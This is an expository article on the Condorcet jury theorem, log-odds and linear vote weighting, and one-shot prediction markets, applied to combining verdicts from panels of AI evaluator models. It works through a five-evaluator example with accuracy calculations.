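# Prediction markets as weighted majority votes, and their use for panels of AI evaluators

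## The jury theorem, evaluation panels and prediction markets

A group can settle a yes-or-no question by voting or betting. In a weighted majority vote, more reliable members' votes count for more, and the answer with the greater total weight wins. In a prediction market, members buy and sell contracts that pay out if the answer is yes, and the contract's price serves as the group's opinion. Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi (2023) proved in *Condorcet Markets* that under certain conditions the two procedures pick the same answer, even though the market's operator never learns how reliable any of the traders is.

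Testers of AI systems lack that knowledge. They now often ask several AI models whether another system's answer is correct or its response is safe, and combine the verdicts. An evaluator is a person or an AI model that judges such a question, and an evaluation panel is a group of evaluators whose judgements on the same item are combined into one verdict. Some models on a panel are right more often than others, but nobody knows by how much on a new task, and testers usually give each model one vote despite these differences.

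### Condorcet's theorem

The theory of group accuracy goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who asked in his *Essai* of 1785 when the majority of an assembly or court is likely to be right. The jury theorem named after him is partly a later construction. Paroush (1998), in *Stay away from fair coins*, points out that the *Essai* does not state the theorem explicitly and presents only hypothetical cases of it, from which the economist Duncan Black formulated the theorem in 1958.

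*Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) lists the theorem's assumptions. There are exactly two answers, one of them correct, and each is equally likely beforehand to be the correct one. Every member has the same probability q of judging correctly, called the member's competence, and q is greater than one half. The members' errors are independent, and the group decides by simple majority. Under these assumptions, a larger group's majority is more likely to be right (with odd numbers, to avoid ties), and this probability approaches certainty as the group grows.

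The formula, which Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, set out, adds up the chances of every outcome in which more than half of the n members are right:

P(n, q) = Σ C(n, k) · q^k · (1 − q)^(n−k), summed over all k greater than n/2.

Here k is the number of correct votes and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k members cast them. If evaluators err independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is correct with probability 0.648 for a panel of three, 0.733 for nine and 0.846 for twenty-five. Accuracy rises slowly with panel size, and even the panel of twenty-five is slightly less accurate than a single evaluator that is right 85% of the time.

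Wolitzky (2022), in *Information Aggregation and The Wisdom of Crowds*, gives a short argument for why a larger group's majority is more likely to be right. Two members added to an odd-sized group can change the result only if the existing margin is a single vote, so we can suppose that the others split evenly and one last member cast the deciding vote. The new members correct a wrong decision when that member is wrong and both of them are right, which has probability q²(1 − q). They overturn a right decision when that member is right and both of them are wrong, which has probability q(1 − q)². At q = 0.6 these probabilities are 0.144 and 0.096, so the new members are more likely to correct a wrong decision than to overturn a right one. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty by the law of large numbers, because the share of correct votes settles near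 q, which is above one half.

When voters are equally competent and the prior odds are even, no rule for combining their votes makes fewer mistakes than simple majority. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) derives this from Bayes' rule by showing that the answer with more votes is always more probable.

The jury theorem assumes that evaluators' errors are independent given the truth, meaning that once the correct answer is fixed, learning that one evaluator erred gives no information about whether another did. Keeping the evaluators apart does not guarantee this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* entry explains that people who reason alike and use similar evidence make highly correlated judgements.

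### When the members are not equally good

When evaluators differ in competence, a larger panel can be less accurate. Suppose two evaluators with competence 0.6 join a panel that consists of one evaluator with competence 0.9. The majority of three is right if the strong evaluator and at least one of the others are right (0.9 × 0.84), or if the strong one is wrong and both others are right (0.1 × 0.36). The total is 0.792, almost eleven percentage points below the strong evaluator's own accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that weaker newcomers lower the average competence but also make it easier to outvote an individual's mistake, and that either effect can prevail. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes that accuracy may fall only at first. In this example, it takes about thirty newcomers at 0.6 for the group to match the strong evaluator alone.

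In a small group, average competence is a poor predictor of whether the majority will be right. Owen and colleagues give the example of three voters with competences 1, 0.28 and 0.28. Their average is 0.52, yet the majority is right with probability only 0.4816, because the infallible voter is outvoted whenever both of the others are wrong. Competences of 0.72, 0.72 and 0 average only 0.48, but the majority is right more than half the time. Unequal competence can also help a group. Arrhenius and Markström compare three voters at 0.7, whose majority is right with probability 0.784, with a group at 1, 1 and 0.1, which has the same average and never errs. The majority's accuracy depends on how competence is distributed among the voters, but a simple majority gives every vote the same weight.

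For very large groups, the members' average accuracy becomes informative again, but it is not enough that every member beats a coin toss. Paroush shows this by constructing a group in which the first member is good and each later one beats a coin by a smaller margin. The margins shrink so fast that all the later members together never outweigh the first. The majority therefore can never do better than the first member alone, however many join, and in the worst cases of this kind its accuracy falls towards one half.

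Paroush's remedy is to require every competence to be at least one half plus some fixed amount. Owen and colleagues require only that the average competence stay at a fixed level above one half. The probability that the majority is correct then still approaches one, even if some members do worse than a coin toss. (If the average is exactly one half, the limit can lie anywhere from about 0.39 to 0.61.) Arrhenius and Markström add that the average may even drift down towards one half as n grows, provided that its excess over one half, multiplied by √n, increases without bound. This is because the excess has to stay large compared with the random scatter in the share of correct votes, which shrinks like 1/√n. Berend and Paroush (1998) worked out necessary and sufficient conditions in *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?*

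None of this helps much with a panel of three or five models, where the small-group examples apply. Giving better evaluators more weight does help such a panel. If every evaluator's competence is known, a simple logarithmic formula gives the most accurate weights.

### From signal to belief

A vote is a yes or a no, whereas a bet depends on a probability. Airiau and colleagues connect the two as follows. Each evaluator receives a private signal that points to one of the answers. The signal is right with probability q, whichever answer is true, and the evaluator knows its own q. Its belief b is the probability that it gives to "yes" after seeing the signal. By Bayes' rule, a "yes" signal leads to

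b = 0.5q / (0.5q + 0.5(1 − q)) = q,

and a "no" signal leads to b = 1 − q. The prior odds are even, so they cancel out. An evaluator with competence 0.7 that receives a "no" signal therefore ends up with a belief of 0.3.

In this model, a trader's belief gives both a vote, which is "yes" above one half and "no" below it, and a competence, which is given by the belief's distance from one half. A trader with a belief of 0.9 will pay more for a "yes" contract than a trader with a belief of 0.6, so the price can reflect reliability without anyone asking traders how reliable they are. The even prior also matters because, as Wolitzky shows, when one answer is much more likely from the start, a single contrary signal may leave the belief on the same side of one half.

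### Panels of AI evaluators

Testers first used single models as judges, then turned to panels to offset the quirks of any one model. Verga and colleagues proposed an early version in 2024, the Panel of LLM Evaluators, or PoLL (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind chatbots). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that their panels of smaller, varied models outperformed single large judges on six datasets, but notes that the comparison was with the average judge, not the best one. In Kohli's own test of nine models, the best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Panels are also used to limit the conflict of interest that arises when judges are among the models being tested. For this reason, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), which ranks models by whether their answers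 stick to a supplied document, averages the verdicts of three models from different companies.

Panels are now a standard feature of testing software. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can have several models mark each answer as correct or incorrect. According to UK AISI's *Model Grading* page, a grade stands only if more than half of the panel returns it. A model whose output contains no readable grade doesn't count as a vote, but the threshold stays the same, so missing grades can leave an item unscored. The page's example panel consists of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5.5 and Llama 3 70B. Llama 3 70B dates from 2024 but has the same vote as the others. Microsoft's *Grader* documentation describes a similar tool that averages the models' scores by default and offers a majority vote as an option. Some testers require unanimity when a wrong acceptance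 would have serious consequences. In *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), a committee of models accepts a piece of database code only if every member approves it.

The best-known safety example is *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Several evaluator models label each response of the tested system as safe or unsafe, and a rule combines their labels into one. MLCommons keeps the rule confidential so that developers cannot use it to get a perfect score. It chose the rule partly to minimize the number of unsafe responses that pass as safe, even though this causes many false alarms. A single number q does not describe such an evaluator well, because its error rate depends on which answer is true. MLCommons also names evaluator error as the largest source of error it has observed in its grades.

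To measure how reliable each model on a panel is, testers have to collect items with known answers from the task at hand and check the model against them. That is expensive, and expense is usually why they turned to models in the first place. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used three models as scorers because doctors could not have scored the more than 10,000 evaluations it needed. The researchers still had to calibrate those models on 300 scores from expert panels, and found them consistently stricter than the experts.

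An evaluator's measured accuracy on one task does not establish its accuracy on another. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test of questions about images, with one automatic check for whether an answer covers the essential facts and another for whether it contradicts them. The two checks scored 72.3 and 78.2 out of 100 against human judgements on macro F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. Kohli found that even the ranking of judges changes between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first of nine on one set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, but third on a second set with the same three possible labels, where Qwen3-32B ranked first. *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Romaniega Sancho, 2021) reaches the same conclusion about human voters, that measuring every competence directly is impractical and perhaps impossible.

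Disagreement among judges can suggest that a panel is unreliable even before its labels are checked against the truth. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a paper on repairing the safety training of openly available models, relies on the majority vote of three judge models. Over some 280,000 responses, pairs of judges agreed only about 36% to 53% of the time, and all three agreed on about 22%. Two evaluators with independent errors and competences q₁ and q₂ agree on a two-way label with probability q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂), which is above one half whenever both are better than chance. So where the labels were two-way, two judges who agreed 36% of the time cannot both have been better than chance, unless their errors tended to fall on different items. We cannot tell from the disagreement which judge was at fault, and the majority vote counted them equally.

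### Prediction markets

In the simplest prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays 1 if a stated event occurs and nothing otherwise. Economists call this contract an Arrow security, after Kenneth Arrow. A yes-or-no question has two such securities, one for each answer. Holding one of each guarantees a payment of 1, so if the "yes" security costs p, the "no" security costs 1 − p. A trader who assigns probability b to "yes" expects to gain b − p on each "yes" security, and so buys "yes" when b is above p and "no" when b is below p. At resolution, somebody declares which answer was true and the securities for that answer pay.

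The price in a prediction market is usually read as a probability. In a spring 2022 lecture, Wolitzky gave the example of a contract that would pay $1 if Donald Trump became the Republican presidential nominee in 2024. It cost 38 cents, which is naturally read as a 38% chance that he would be nominated. This reading draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that prices gather information scattered among many people. According to Wolitzky, the Iowa Electronic Markets, which opened with the 1988 US presidential election, have beaten about three quarters of opinion polls.

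Still, a price is not necessarily any trader's belief or the average of all their beliefs, because it depends on how much each trader stakes. Wolitzky shows that if all traders stake the same amount, the price settles between the median belief and one half, so it understates the group's confidence. Traders may also move a price because they like how it looks, which is easy when little money is at stake. Airiau and colleagues need to know only whether the price is above or below one half. They take that as the group's decision and match it with a weighted vote.

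### A panel of five

One of their numerical examples can represent an AI evaluation panel. Five evaluators, with competences of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, judge whether an answer is correct. The panel's organiser does not know these competences. The first and last evaluators receive a signal that the answer is correct, and the other three receive a signal that it is incorrect.

| Evaluator | Competence | Vote | Belief that the answer is correct |
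|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | correct | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.7 | incorrect | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | incorrect | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | incorrect | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.6 | correct | 0.6 |

A simple majority returns "incorrect" by three votes to two, even though the one evaluator that is right nine times out of ten disagrees. Evaluators 3 and 5 are equally competent and voted differently, so their votes cancel. That leaves one evaluator with a competence of 0.9 against two with competences of 0.7 and 0.6, and the verdict depends on how much weight each competence should get.

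## How much weight each evaluator should get

If evaluators err independently and the organiser knows how accurate each one is, Bayes' rule determines how much weight each vote should get. The weight rises almost linearly with accuracy for mediocre evaluators, then steeply as accuracy approaches 100%.

### The log-odds rule

Suppose that evaluator i has competence qᵢ and that both answers are equally likely beforehand. A "yes" vote has probability qᵢ if the answer is "yes" and 1 − qᵢ if it is "no", so it multiplies the odds of "yes" by qᵢ/(1 − qᵢ). A "no" vote divides them by the same factor. Independence lets us multiply the factors of all the votes:

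P(yes | votes) / P(no | votes) = [product of qᵢ/(1 − qᵢ) over the "yes" voters] / [product of qᵢ/(1 − qᵢ) over the "no" voters].

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

ln(odds of "yes") = Σ wᵢ over the "yes" voters − Σ wᵢ over the "no" voters, where wᵢ = ln(qᵢ/(1 − qᵢ)).

"Yes" is more probable than "no" exactly when the "yes" voters have the greater total weight. The log-odds rule picks the side with the greater total weight, so it always returns the more probable answer, and no other rule that uses only the votes can be right more often. Uneven prior odds would add a constant to the sum. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published the result in 1982. Bernard Grofman, Guillermo Owen and Scott Feld gave the same weights in 1983 in *Thirteen theorems in search of the truth*, and Lloyd Shapley and Grofman discussed them at length in 1984.

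*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2018) proves that the log-odds rule is optimal in a way that also gives its accuracy. Any set of votes divides the panel into two camps, one of which is right. A voting rule has to pick one camp's answer, and the log-odds rule picks the answer of the camp more likely to be right. To calculate its accuracy, take the probability that the first camp is right and the second wrong, and the probability of the reverse, then add up the larger of the two over all possible divisions. A panel of five can divide in sixteen ways, counting unanimity as one.

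An evaluator with competence below one half gets a negative weight, which reverses its vote. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, points out that an evaluator with competence 0.3 is therefore as useful as one with 0.7. This works only if the evaluator doesn't change how it votes in response. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*, prefer to ignore such evaluators, because a malicious one could start voting correctly, and its reversed vote would then count toward the wrong answer. As competence approaches one, the weights grow without limit, and Romaniega Sancho replaces them with bounded ones for use in real elections.

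The optimality proof covers questions with two answers, as Liu and Etesami (2025) stress in *Online Mixture of Experts*. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) uses a version for more answers, which assumes that an evaluator's errors are spread evenly over the m wrong answers. The weight is then ln(qm/(1 − q)). On a question with four options (m = 3), an evaluator that is right 40% of the time (q = 0.4) gets a positive weight, 0.69, because guessing would be right only 25% of the time.

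### Three rules for the panel of five

In the running example, the competences of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 give log-odds weights of 2.20, 0.85, 0.41, 0.41 and 0.41. The weights of the two votes for "correct" total 2.60, and those of the three votes for "incorrect" total 1.66. The difference of 0.94 corresponds to odds of 2.57 to 1, so the answer is correct with probability 0.72, although the simple majority voted against it.

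*Distributed Weighting of Experts* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2022) uses the same five competences to show that the log-odds rule can make one member a dictator. The first evaluator's weight is 2.20 and the other four add up to 2.06, so the first evaluator decides every item alone. The other votes still affect how confident the organiser should be. The verdict is right with probability 0.986 when all four agree with the first evaluator, and 0.533 when all four disagree.

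The log-odds rule is therefore 90.0% accurate on this panel, the same as the first evaluator alone. To calculate the accuracy of a simple majority, we can group the cases by how many of the two strongest evaluators are right, then work out how many of the other three must be right for the majority to be correct.

| Evaluators 1 and 2 | Probability | Right votes needed from the other three | Probability of getting them | Product |
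|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.63 | at least 1 | 0.936 | 0.590 |
| Exactly one right | 0.34 | at least 2 | 0.648 | 0.220 |
| Both wrong | 0.03 | all 3 | 0.216 | 0.006 |

The products add up to 81.6%. One more rule matters here because some betting markets reproduce it. It uses linear weights, which are proportional to 2q − 1, the amount by which an evaluator beats a coin toss. The five weights are 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The first evaluator no longer dictates, since the other four together have a weight of 1.0, but they can overrule it only when they all agree. All four are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.4³ = 0.0192 and all four are right with probability 0.7 × 0.6³ = 0.1512. The accuracy is

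0.9 × (1 − 0.0192) + 0.1 × 0.1512 = 0.898.

Linear weights thus lower the panel's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The two weighted rules disagree only when the first evaluator disagrees with all the others. That happens on about 3% of items, and on those items the two rules' answers are almost equally likely to be correct.

This panel has a dictator, but not every panel does. Romaniega Sancho describes an example from Shapley and Grofman in which five members have competences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Following one of the two strong members is right 90% of the time, and a simple majority is right 87.7% of the time. Log-odds weights let the two strong members decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't, which is right 92.7% of the time.

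### Why linear weights come so close

Writing x for 2q − 1, we can expand the log-odds weight as a series:

ln(q/(1 − q)) = 2x + 2x³/3 + 2x⁵/5 + …

Near one half, x is small and only the first term matters. It equals 4(q − ½), which is a linear weight. (Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes no verdict.)

| Competence | Log-odds weight | 4(q − ½) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 1.01 |
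| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.60 | 1.37 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.96 | 2.34 |

The two scales diverge only for very reliable evaluators. Suppose a panel has one evaluator with an accuracy of 0.99 and three with an accuracy of 0.7. With log-odds weights, the first evaluator always decides the verdict, so the panel's error rate is 1%. Linear weights let the other three overrule it when they agree, which raises the error rate to 3.3%.

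Berend and Kontorovich searched numerically for the panels on which linear weights do worst compared with optimal weights. They found that the ratio of the two error rates can be arbitrarily large, but they conjecture that the difference never exceeds 1/16. A panel with one infallible evaluator and two whose accuracy is just above 0.75 can bring the difference arbitrarily close to 1/16. Together, the two have slightly more linear weight than the infallible one, so they outvote it when both are wrong, which happens about one time in sixteen.

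The more the evaluators differ in competence, the more weighting can improve on a simple majority. Li shows that when all competences are close to one half, the gain from log-odds weights, measured by a standard bound on the error rate, is proportional to the variance of the competences. This fits simulations by Baharad and others, which Abramowitz and Mattei cite, in which equal weights did nearly as well as the best weights unless competences varied widely.

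### Bounds on the error rate

Counting every division of the panel soon becomes impractical, since a panel of fifty can divide in more than 500 trillion ways. Berend and Kontorovich therefore bound the error rate of the log-odds rule using a single number, the committee potential:

Φ = Σ (qᵢ − ½) ln(qᵢ/(1 − qᵢ)).

"Consistency of Weighted Majority Votes" bounds the error rate of a panel whose evaluators err independently and whose votes are weighted by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is an evaluator's probability of being right. The bounds depend on Φ, the sum of (p − 1/2) ln(p/(1 − p)) over all evaluators. The error rate is at most e^(−Φ/2) and at least 3/(4[1 + e^(2Φ + 4√Φ)]), so it approaches zero as the panel grows exactly when Φ grows without limit. An evaluator with p = 0.9 adds 0.88 to Φ and one with p = 0.6 adds 0.04, so by this measure the first is worth about twenty-two of the second.

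These bounds are too loose to be useful for small panels. In the running example, Φ = 1.17, which places the error rate between 0.1% and 55.7%, although the true rate is 10%. *Sharp bounds on aggregate expert error* (Kontorovich and Avital, 2024) gives tighter bounds. Its upper bound is half the product of 2√(q(1 − q)) over all evaluators, and for even priors it matches one by Manino and others. Together with the paper's new lower bound, it puts the panel's error rate between 7.6% and 25.9%.

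### Weights from test items

In practice the organiser has to work with elicited competences, meaning ones it has asked for, measured or estimated. An evaluator that gets k of m test items right has an estimated competence of k/m.

Putting k/m straight into the log-odds formula gives infinite weight to an evaluator that gets every test item right, which can easily happen when m is small. An evaluator with competence 0.9 gets ten out of ten right 35% of the time. Berend and Kontorovich analyse two ways to avoid this. One is to use the linear weight k/m − ½, which is always finite. A single test item per evaluator can then be enough if the panel is large enough. For 500 evaluators with competence 0.7, their bound on the error rate is 0.2%. For the panel of five, the same bound is 92%, which is too high to be useful.

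The other way is to start from a prior distribution over competences. If every competence between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the best weight is

ln((k + 1)/(m − k + 1)).

An evaluator with ten right answers out of ten then gets a weight of 2.40, as if its competence were 0.917. This rule is optimal on average if the prior is right, but Berend and Kontorovich could not find a useful bound on its error rate.

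They do have a guarantee for the plain log-odds formula when m is large, but it requires many test items. To ensure with 95% confidence that all five weights in the running example are within 0.4 of their true values, the sufficient condition requires about 7,700 items for the evaluator at 0.9. This condition is very conservative. By the usual normal approximation, fewer than 300 items would be enough for that evaluator on its own.

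In their simulations with five evaluators, the plain log-odds formula overtook linear weights at about 13 test items per evaluator on a panel chosen to make linear weights look bad. When the competences were drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, it took about 60. The Bayesian weights did best at every sample size in this second experiment, where their prior was correct. An organiser with a few dozen test items should therefore use the Bayesian weights or the linear ones.

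Li tested learned weights on real AI judges using two benchmarks, JudgeBench and RewardBench. Half of each benchmark was used to estimate the judges' competences and the other half to score the verdicts. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers, with one objectively correct answer in each pair, and Li's panel for it had 38 judges. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, and its panel had 104 judges.

| Rule | Accuracy on JudgeBench | Accuracy on RewardBench |
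|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 70.4% | 90.2% |
| Weights based on accuracy | 70.7% | 91.0% |
| Log-odds weights | 73.9% | 93.6% |
| Bayesian weights, three best judges only | 80.3% | 95.7% |

Log-odds weights beat the simple majority by about three points on both benchmarks, but keeping only three judges helped more. If the judges erred independently and the weights were exact, dropping judges could not have helped more, because a weak judge's vote would do no harm. The judges probably shared errors. Kohli's nine judges reached 72.0% by majority, whereas independent errors would have given about 94%. Li's log-odds rule was also badly overconfident on JudgeBench. Its probabilities scored worse than the simple majority's on log loss, a measure that penalizes confident mistakes, until Li recalibrated them on the labelled half.

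With enough labels, an organiser could drop the independence assumption and build a table of how often "yes" is true for each complete pattern of votes. Seven judges with two possible votes each can produce 128 patterns, many of which may never turn up among the test items. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared such tables with simpler methods, including log-odds weights, on four benchmarks, using between 20 and 800 labels to fit each method. The simpler methods had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, though the difference was statistically clear in only 11. The table had lower error on artificial data in which the right answer depended on the joint pattern of six judges' votes, once the labels covered every pattern.

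### When the estimates are wrong

A small mistake in an elicited competence often changes nothing, because a verdict changes only when the other side becomes the heavier one. Bai and colleagues show that accuracy therefore changes in steps as an elicited competence varies. In the panel of five, if the organiser misjudges only the first evaluator's competence, any estimate above 0.887 leaves that evaluator a dictator, and accuracy stays at 90.0%. Accuracy is 89.8% for estimates between 0.778 and 0.887, and 85.0% for estimates between 0.609 and 0.778. If the organiser estimates this evaluator, the best of the five, at 0.6, accuracy falls to 75.4%, well below that of a simple majority.

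Bai and colleagues conclude from similar curves for four sources that overestimating a source usually does more harm than underestimating it, and they advise organisers to err on the low side. The panel of five is a counterexample. Overestimating a weak evaluator at 0.9 reduces accuracy to 83.4%, a smaller loss than underestimating the strong one at 0.6. Caution about high scores is still reasonable, because weight rises steeply at that end of the scale. Mistaking 0.9 for 0.99 adds 2.4 to an evaluator's weight, while mistaking 0.6 for 0.69 adds 0.4.

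Bai and colleagues also prove two results about competence estimates that are right on average, meaning that evaluators with an elicited competence of 0.7 have true competences averaging 0.7. First, the accuracy that the organiser calculates from such estimates equals, on average, the accuracy that the panel achieves, so an organiser who calculates 90% can expect the panel to be right 90% of the time. Raw test scores do not meet this condition, since evaluators who answer all ten test questions correctly have true competences that average less than 1.

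The second result limits how much accuracy the organiser loses by not knowing the true competences. If each one lies within δᵢ of its estimate q̂ᵢ, and A is the accuracy calculated from the estimates, the expected loss is at most

(1 − A)/2 × Σ δᵢ/(1 − q̂ᵢ).

If the running example's competences are estimates and every δᵢ is 0.05, the bound is 5.2 percentage points, or 4.3 in a sharper version. The real loss is much smaller, about 0.4 points in the worst case, where each true competence is independently 0.05 above or below its estimate with equal probability. This figure comes from counting all the cases.

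The reference labels for the test items may be wrong. If they are right with probability r, independently of the evaluators, an evaluator with competence q agrees with them with probability rq + (1 − r)(1 − q). Faulty labels pull every elicited competence towards one half, where log-odds weights are nearly linear. Abramowitz and Mattei calculate that the first evaluator remains a dictator only if the labels are right more than 96.2% of the time. Labels that are right 60% of the time still produce weights that give 89.8% accuracy, the same as linear weights. But their calculation assumes unlimited test items. With labels this poor, the five elicited competences lie between 0.52 and 0.58, and it takes a very large test to tell them apart.

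### What the organiser has to supply

The log-odds rule requires an estimate of each evaluator's competence on the kind of question being asked. A test of 100 correctly labelled items gives a margin of error of about six percentage points either side of an elicited competence of 0.9, so the evaluator's weight could be anything from 1.7 to 3.2. Depending on where the weight falls in that range, the evaluator either decides every verdict alone or can be overruled by the others. An evaluator that errs more often on one answer than on the other needs a separate competence for each answer, and estimating both takes a larger test.

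The organiser also needs labels for choosing the panel and checking the result. Zhu and colleagues set aside 200 to 600 labels per benchmark for this, separate from those they used to fit the weights. The right panel size depends on the task. When they used their vote-pattern tables with panels drawn from the same seven judges, the best panels averaged 4.5 judges for safety questions, 2.2 for mathematics and 2.6 for code. Liu and Etesami avoid a separate test by updating the weights as the panel works, but somebody still has to score each evaluator's answers.

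Asking the evaluators how reliable they are would take less work, but the log-odds rule gives more weight to an evaluator that exaggerates its reliability. If one of the weak members of the panel of five claimed a competence of 0.99, its weight of 4.60 would exceed the other four weights combined, so it would decide every vote and the panel's accuracy would fall to 60%.

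## How a one-shot betting market reproduces a weighted vote

An evaluator that only states its competence can exaggerate without penalty. In a betting market, it has to back the claim with its own money, and the size of its bet can serve as the weight of its vote. Airiau and colleagues study three versions of such a market. The first reproduces the simple majority, the second reproduces the vote with linear weights, and the third approaches the log-odds rule.

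### The market

Every evaluator starts with one unit of money. After seeing its signal, it stakes part of that money on "yes" or on "no" and keeps the rest as cash. A "yes" security costs p and a "no" security costs 1 − p. A trader that stakes s on "yes" therefore buys s/p securities and ends up with

1 − s + s/p if the answer is "yes", and 1 − s if it is "no".

For example, at a price of 0.4, a trader who starts with 1 and stakes 0.5 buys 1.25 securities, and finishes with 1.75 if they pay out or 0.5 if they don't. Traders bet on only one side, but they lose nothing by this because a pair of opposite securities is equivalent to cash.

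The operator makes neither a profit nor a loss. It sells equally many securities of each kind, so that the losers' stakes pay the winners. If traders stake Y in total on "yes" and N on "no", the numbers of securities match when

Y/p = N/(1 − p), which gives p = Y/(Y + N).

The price is thus the share of the staked money that is on "yes". Manski (2005) notes in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* that a racetrack betting pool works the same way if the track returns all the money to the bettors.

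A price is a competitive equilibrium if the bets balance in this sense when every trader makes its preferred stake at that price. Traders ignore the effect of their own stakes on the price.

### Why the stake at a price of one half is a vote weight

The group's answer depends only on whether the equilibrium price is above or below one half, so we can find the answer without calculating the price. Suppose the operator tries a price of one half. If the traders want more "yes" securities than "no" securities at that price, the equilibrium price must be higher, since raising the price makes "yes" less attractive and "no" more attractive. If they want more "no" securities, the equilibrium price is below one half.

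At the trial price of one half, both securities cost the same, so we can compare amounts of money instead of numbers of securities. An evaluator with competence q has a belief of q or 1 − q, depending on its signal. It stakes the same amount either way, on the answer its signal favors, and that amount is the weight of its vote. The voting rule that a market reproduces therefore depends only on how much an evaluator with competence q would stake at this price.

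Airiau and colleagues take a longer route and, for the first two markets, calculate the equilibrium price itself.

### Risk-neutral traders and the simple majority

A risk-neutral trader maximizes the amount of money it expects to have on average. If it believes "yes" with probability b and the price is p, it expects to gain b − p on each "yes" security, so it stakes everything on "yes" when b is above p and everything on "no" when b is below p. At a price of one half, an evaluator that is right 51% of the time and one that is right 99% of the time both stake their whole unit, so all votes have equal weight and the market returns the simple majority's answer.

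In equilibrium, the price equals the share of traders who stake on "yes", and these traders are the ones whose beliefs exceed the price. (Traders whose belief equals the price are indifferent to what they stake, so their stakes can make up any difference between the share and the price.) The price p is therefore the (1 − p)-quantile of the beliefs, meaning that a share 1 − p of the beliefs fall below it.

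The panel's five evaluators have beliefs of 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 that the answer is correct. The equilibrium price is 0.40 because evaluators 1 and 5 stake everything on "correct" and the other three stake everything on "incorrect", which puts two fifths of the money on "correct". The market's answer is "incorrect", the same as the majority's. Evaluator 1's confidence has no effect on the price, which would still be 0.40 if its belief were 0.61 or 0.99.

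Airiau and colleagues state that the equilibrium is unique, but strictly, only the price is. Their second example has four evaluators with competences of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and only the first receives a "yes" signal. The price is again 0.40, which is also the probability the other three assign to "yes". The bets balance at this price if each of the three stakes half its money on "no", but also if two of them stake everything on "no" and the last stakes a third of its money on "yes".

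Manski derived the same pricing rule for a large population of traders and found that the price reveals little about their average belief. At a price of p, the average can lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p², which for a price of 0.40 means between 0.16 and 0.64. Manski's 2004 working paper applies the formula to a contract on whether Saddam Hussein would lose power in Iraq by June 2003. The contract cost 0.75 in early October 2002. If the traders were risk-neutral, their average belief could have been anything from 0.56 to 0.94.

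### Kelly traders and linear weights

A Kelly trader maximises the expected logarithm of its final money. On a logarithmic scale, the loss from halving its money equals the gain from doubling it, and losing everything is infinitely bad, so a Kelly trader never stakes its whole unit unless it is certain. J. L. Kelly described this strategy in 1956, and it makes a bettor's wealth grow fastest over a long series of bets.

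A Kelly trader whose belief is above the price chooses s to maximise

b ln(1 + s(1 − p)/p) + (1 − b) ln(1 − s).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

b(1 − p)/(p + s(1 − p)) = (1 − b)/(1 − s), and hence s = (b − p)/(1 − p).

(An appendix to *Condorcet Markets* misprints the denominator as 1 − b.) By the same reasoning, a trader whose belief b is below the price p stakes (p − b)/p on "no". At a price of one half, an evaluator with competence q stakes (q − ½)/½ = 2q − 1. This stake equals the evaluator's linear weight, so the market gives the same answer as a vote with linear weights.

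The equilibrium price also has a simple form. When we put these stakes into the balancing condition, both sides have the same divisor, p(1 − p), and it cancels. What remains is

Σ (bᵢ − p) over the "yes" side = Σ (p − bᵢ) over the "no" side,

so the differences between beliefs and price add up to zero, and the price is the average belief. For the panel of five, this is 2.6/5 = 0.52, and the market's answer is "correct".

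| Evaluator | Belief | Stake | Final money if the answer is correct | Final money if it is incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.79 on "correct" | 1.73 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.42 on "incorrect" | 0.58 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.23 on "incorrect" | 0.77 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.23 on "incorrect" | 0.77 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.17 on "correct" | 1.15 | 0.83 |

Evaluator 1 stakes almost five times as much as evaluator 5, although nobody has told the operator that evaluator 1 is more reliable. Linear weights are almost as accurate as log-odds weights on this panel, so switching from risk-neutral to Kelly traders gives most of the benefit of weighting.

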